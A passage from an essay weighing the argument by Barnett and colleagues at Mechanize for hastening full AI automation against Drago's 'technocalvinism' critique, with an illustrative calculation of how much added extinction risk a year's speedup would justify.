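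AI companies sometimes copy each other's safety practices, as OpenAI did with outside evaluators, but a leading company also speeds up its rivals. Someone who joins a company to influence it has to expect that the good they do will outweigh the help they give to the rest of its work. It helps to write down beforehand what would make them resign and show it to someone outside the company, because people whose income and friendships depend on a project easily find reasons to stay.

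### From inevitable to desirable

Barnett and colleagues don't need most of these excuses, because they think the project is good. Besides wealth and medical cures, they hope that automated research might end chronic pain, improve people's thinking and let them shape their own emotions precisely. They use the inevitability of full automation to rule out never automating, not to show that automation is good. That leaves a choice between hastening automation and waiting for others to bring it about. If the result is good, they conclude, sooner is better.

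This conclusion follows only if the result will be equally good whenever it arrives. A patient who must eventually have an operation may still be wise to wait until the surgeon has had more practice. Similarly, full automation may be worth delaying if an extra year would allow better safety research or fairer laws.

Drago also asks how ordinary people would pay for life-extending treatment if wages collapse, which Barnett thinks is likely. Barnett answers that other income would support them. But he has also written that people might lose their wealth to expropriation or violent revolution, and that AI might then be bad for human welfare. In an older essay, Barnett argued that people are naturally selfish, which Drago takes as a reason not to rely on the generosity of whoever owns the AI.

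### What a year's haste is worth

Because Barnett and colleagues base much of their case on lives saved, it is possible to work out how much danger those lives would justify. The calculation is the one for a year's delay in reverse. If bringing AI forward by a year saved all of the 60 million people who would otherwise die, out of some 8 billion, the haste would stop being worthwhile once it added more than this to the chance of human extinction:

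60 million / 8 billion = 0.75%

An added risk of 0.75 percentage points means 60 million expected deaths, the same number that the haste would save. The calculation makes these assumptions:

- AI ends all deaths as soon as it arrives.
- Extinction would kill everyone now alive.
- Every death counts equally, whatever the person's age.
- People who haven't been born yet don't count.
- AI causes no other harm, such as poverty or a permanent loss of political influence, and brings no benefit except longer lives.
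- AI doesn't change the risk of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war.

The first assumption favors haste far more than is realistic, because even a perfect cure takes time to test, manufacture and distribute. Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption changed | Added risk at which a year's haste stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 points |
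| AI prevents only a tenth of deaths | 0.075 points |
| Years of life count instead of deaths: each person saved gains 15, while extinction costs the average person 45 | 0.25 points |
| The roughly 12 billion people due to be born in the next century also count | 0.3 points |

Nobody knows how much risk a year's haste would add. Barnett has argued that a pause wouldn't meaningfully reduce the chance of AI systems taking power by force. If the same is true of extinction risk in general, the added risk is close to zero and haste is worthwhile in every row. But if the total risk is 10% and an extra year of preparation would remove a tenth of it, haste adds one percentage point and isn't worthwhile in any row. If the total risk is 2%, the same preparation removes 0.2 points, and haste is worthwhile in every row except the one where AI prevents a tenth of deaths. So the disagreement is mostly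 about how much safer a year of preparation would make AI, and how quickly AI would start saving lives.

Engineers cannot avoid the question by claiming that their contribution is insignificant. Under the table's original assumptions, an engineer responsible for a thousandth of a one-year speedup saves 60,000 lives if the speedup is safe. If the speedup adds 0.75 percentage points of risk, the engineer's share of the expected deaths is also 60,000.

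### Technocalvinism

Drago calls the view he attributes to Mechanize "technocalvinism". The Protestant reformer John Calvin taught that God decides before people are born who will go to heaven and who will go to hell. Technocalvinists, as Drago defines them, believe that technological development is similarly preordained, so the people who carry it out are blameless.

Determinists don't have to accept that builders are blameless. According to an ancient story, the Stoic philosopher Zeno was beating a slave for theft when the slave protested that he had been fated to steal. Zeno replied that he was fated to be beaten, too. If people's actions are fated, so are their praise and blame. Barnett and colleagues never say that builders are blameless. They justify the work by arguing that it does good, rather than excusing the people who do it.

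Drago also finds it inconsistent to recruit people for something inevitable, arguing that anyone who truly believed a cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything for it. Marx called the workers' revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to bring it about, and Calvin preached constantly to people whose fate he thought God had already settled.

This is the idle argument again, and Chrysippus's answer still works. A Calvinist can say that God saves people *through* preaching. Marx wrote in *Capital* that a society can't skip the stages of its development, but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". Barnett and colleagues can similarly reply that new engineers will affect when full automation arrives but not whether it does, which is all their job advertisement requires.

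The reply defeats the charge of inconsistency, but it means Mechanize can't say its work makes no difference. If bringing automation forward by a day saves lives, Mechanize's engineers deserve some of the credit, and they are equally responsible for any danger that another day of preparation would have removed.

Developers who build what others would build anyway may change the order in which technologies arrive, as well as the date. Drago observes that Mechanize is itself practising differential technological development, because it is trying to speed up full automation before anyone has built good tools for keeping workers competitive. If it succeeds and those tools come no sooner, the order of the two technologies changes.
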